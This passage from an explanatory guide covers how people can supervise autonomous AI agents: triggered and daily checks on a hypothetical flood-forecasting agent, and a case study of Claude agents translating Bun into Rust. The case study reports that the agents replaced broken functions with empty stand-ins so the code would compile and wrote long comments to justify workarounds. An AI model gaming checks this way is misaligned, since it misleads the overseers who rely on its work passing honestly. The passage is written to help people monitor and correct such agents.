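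An event-triggered check can come much sooner than a scheduled one, and the reviewer has some idea where to look. The unusual data transfers triggered AISI's investigation in this way. On the flood run, useful triggers would include any attempt to reach the warning system, any change to the program that scores forecasts, and any message to someone outside the agency. The harness can detect all of these without relying on the agent's account.

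The agent could also request a check when it is unsure or wants to change its plan. These checks are worth having, but an agent that has drifted may not be unsure, so they should supplement the daily check rather than replace it.

### Eleven days on Bun

In May 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated a 535,496-line program from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the project. The program, Bun, runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted it in Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

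At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote 1,300 lines per minute. The final change added just over a million lines. Sumner would have had to read about 64 lines a minute, day and night, to finish them during the project.

Supervision on this scale was possible because Bun already had a thorough set of tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks on one platform. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions. The old program also defined the right behaviour in advance, so the standard could not shift during the work. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong.

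Sumner also spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448. The agents worked on separate branches of the code, so their mistakes did not affect anyone using Bun. Before accepting the result, he confirmed that the tests were really running and that no agent had skipped any.

The agents still went off course. About two minutes into the full translation, they started interfering with each other's unsaved work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. When he later asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The long comments had made the drift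 visible, and he corrected the instructions that produced it instead of repairing each file by hand.

This supervision was light only relative to the amount of code. Sumner says he was "closely monitoring" the agents, and he read their output on most of the 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he had an interest in the project looking good. Some outside evidence suggests that the project worked. In July, Willison found the Rust version inside the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

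Sumner counts 19 known faults that the translation introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. One involved an internal check that contained an instruction the program needed. Zig runs such checks in every version of the program, but Rust leaves this kind out of the released version, so the instruction was missing there while the developers' own version worked normally.

Liu (2026), a software developer, objected in May that code nobody on the team has fully read is a black box to the people who maintain it, however good the tests are. Sumner replies that the new code closely resembles the old, so anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust version. This is a good answer for most of the code, but the resemblance could also mislead a reader, because most of the 19 faults came from lines that looked the same in both languages and behaved differently.

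The flood agent has no old program that already gives the right answers. The research runs in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* didn't have one either, so no failing test could show on the first day that an agent had dropped a promising idea too soon. The hydrologist could still build a partial substitute before the run by choosing ten past floods from outside the reserved years, keeping them hidden from the agent, and having the harness test the newest model on them every night. This would show within a day or so if the forecasts were getting worse, but not whether the agent was right to discard a gauge's older readings.

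### What to examine in half an hour

With only half an hour, the hydrologist should decide in advance what to look at. Passi and Singh recommend concentrating on the few signs that show whether the work still measures what it is supposed to.

She could spend the first five minutes checking the two limits, because a breach might make the rest of the day's results worthless. She could read the access logs and search the agent's files for dates in the reserved years.

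She could spend the next five minutes comparing the newest model with the original, river by river, separating floods from ordinary hours. She could then spend five minutes comparing the agent's current plan with the brief and her list of approved changes. She should check both what the agent has done and what it has failed to undo, such as a temporary rainfall correction.

She should spend the longest part of the check, about ten minutes, tracing one result back to the code and data behind it. She could pick a past flood at random and find out which version of the code made the forecast, which rainfall readings it used and when they became available, and who confirmed any corrections to the gauges. This could expose a shifted clock or an unconfirmed guess that doesn't show in the summary figures.

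That leaves five minutes to read a randomly chosen stretch of the night's log and record a decision. She can let the work continue, correct it or return to an earlier version. If she can't tell whether a change serves the brief, she should pause that part of the work until she can, so the agent doesn't build on it for another day.
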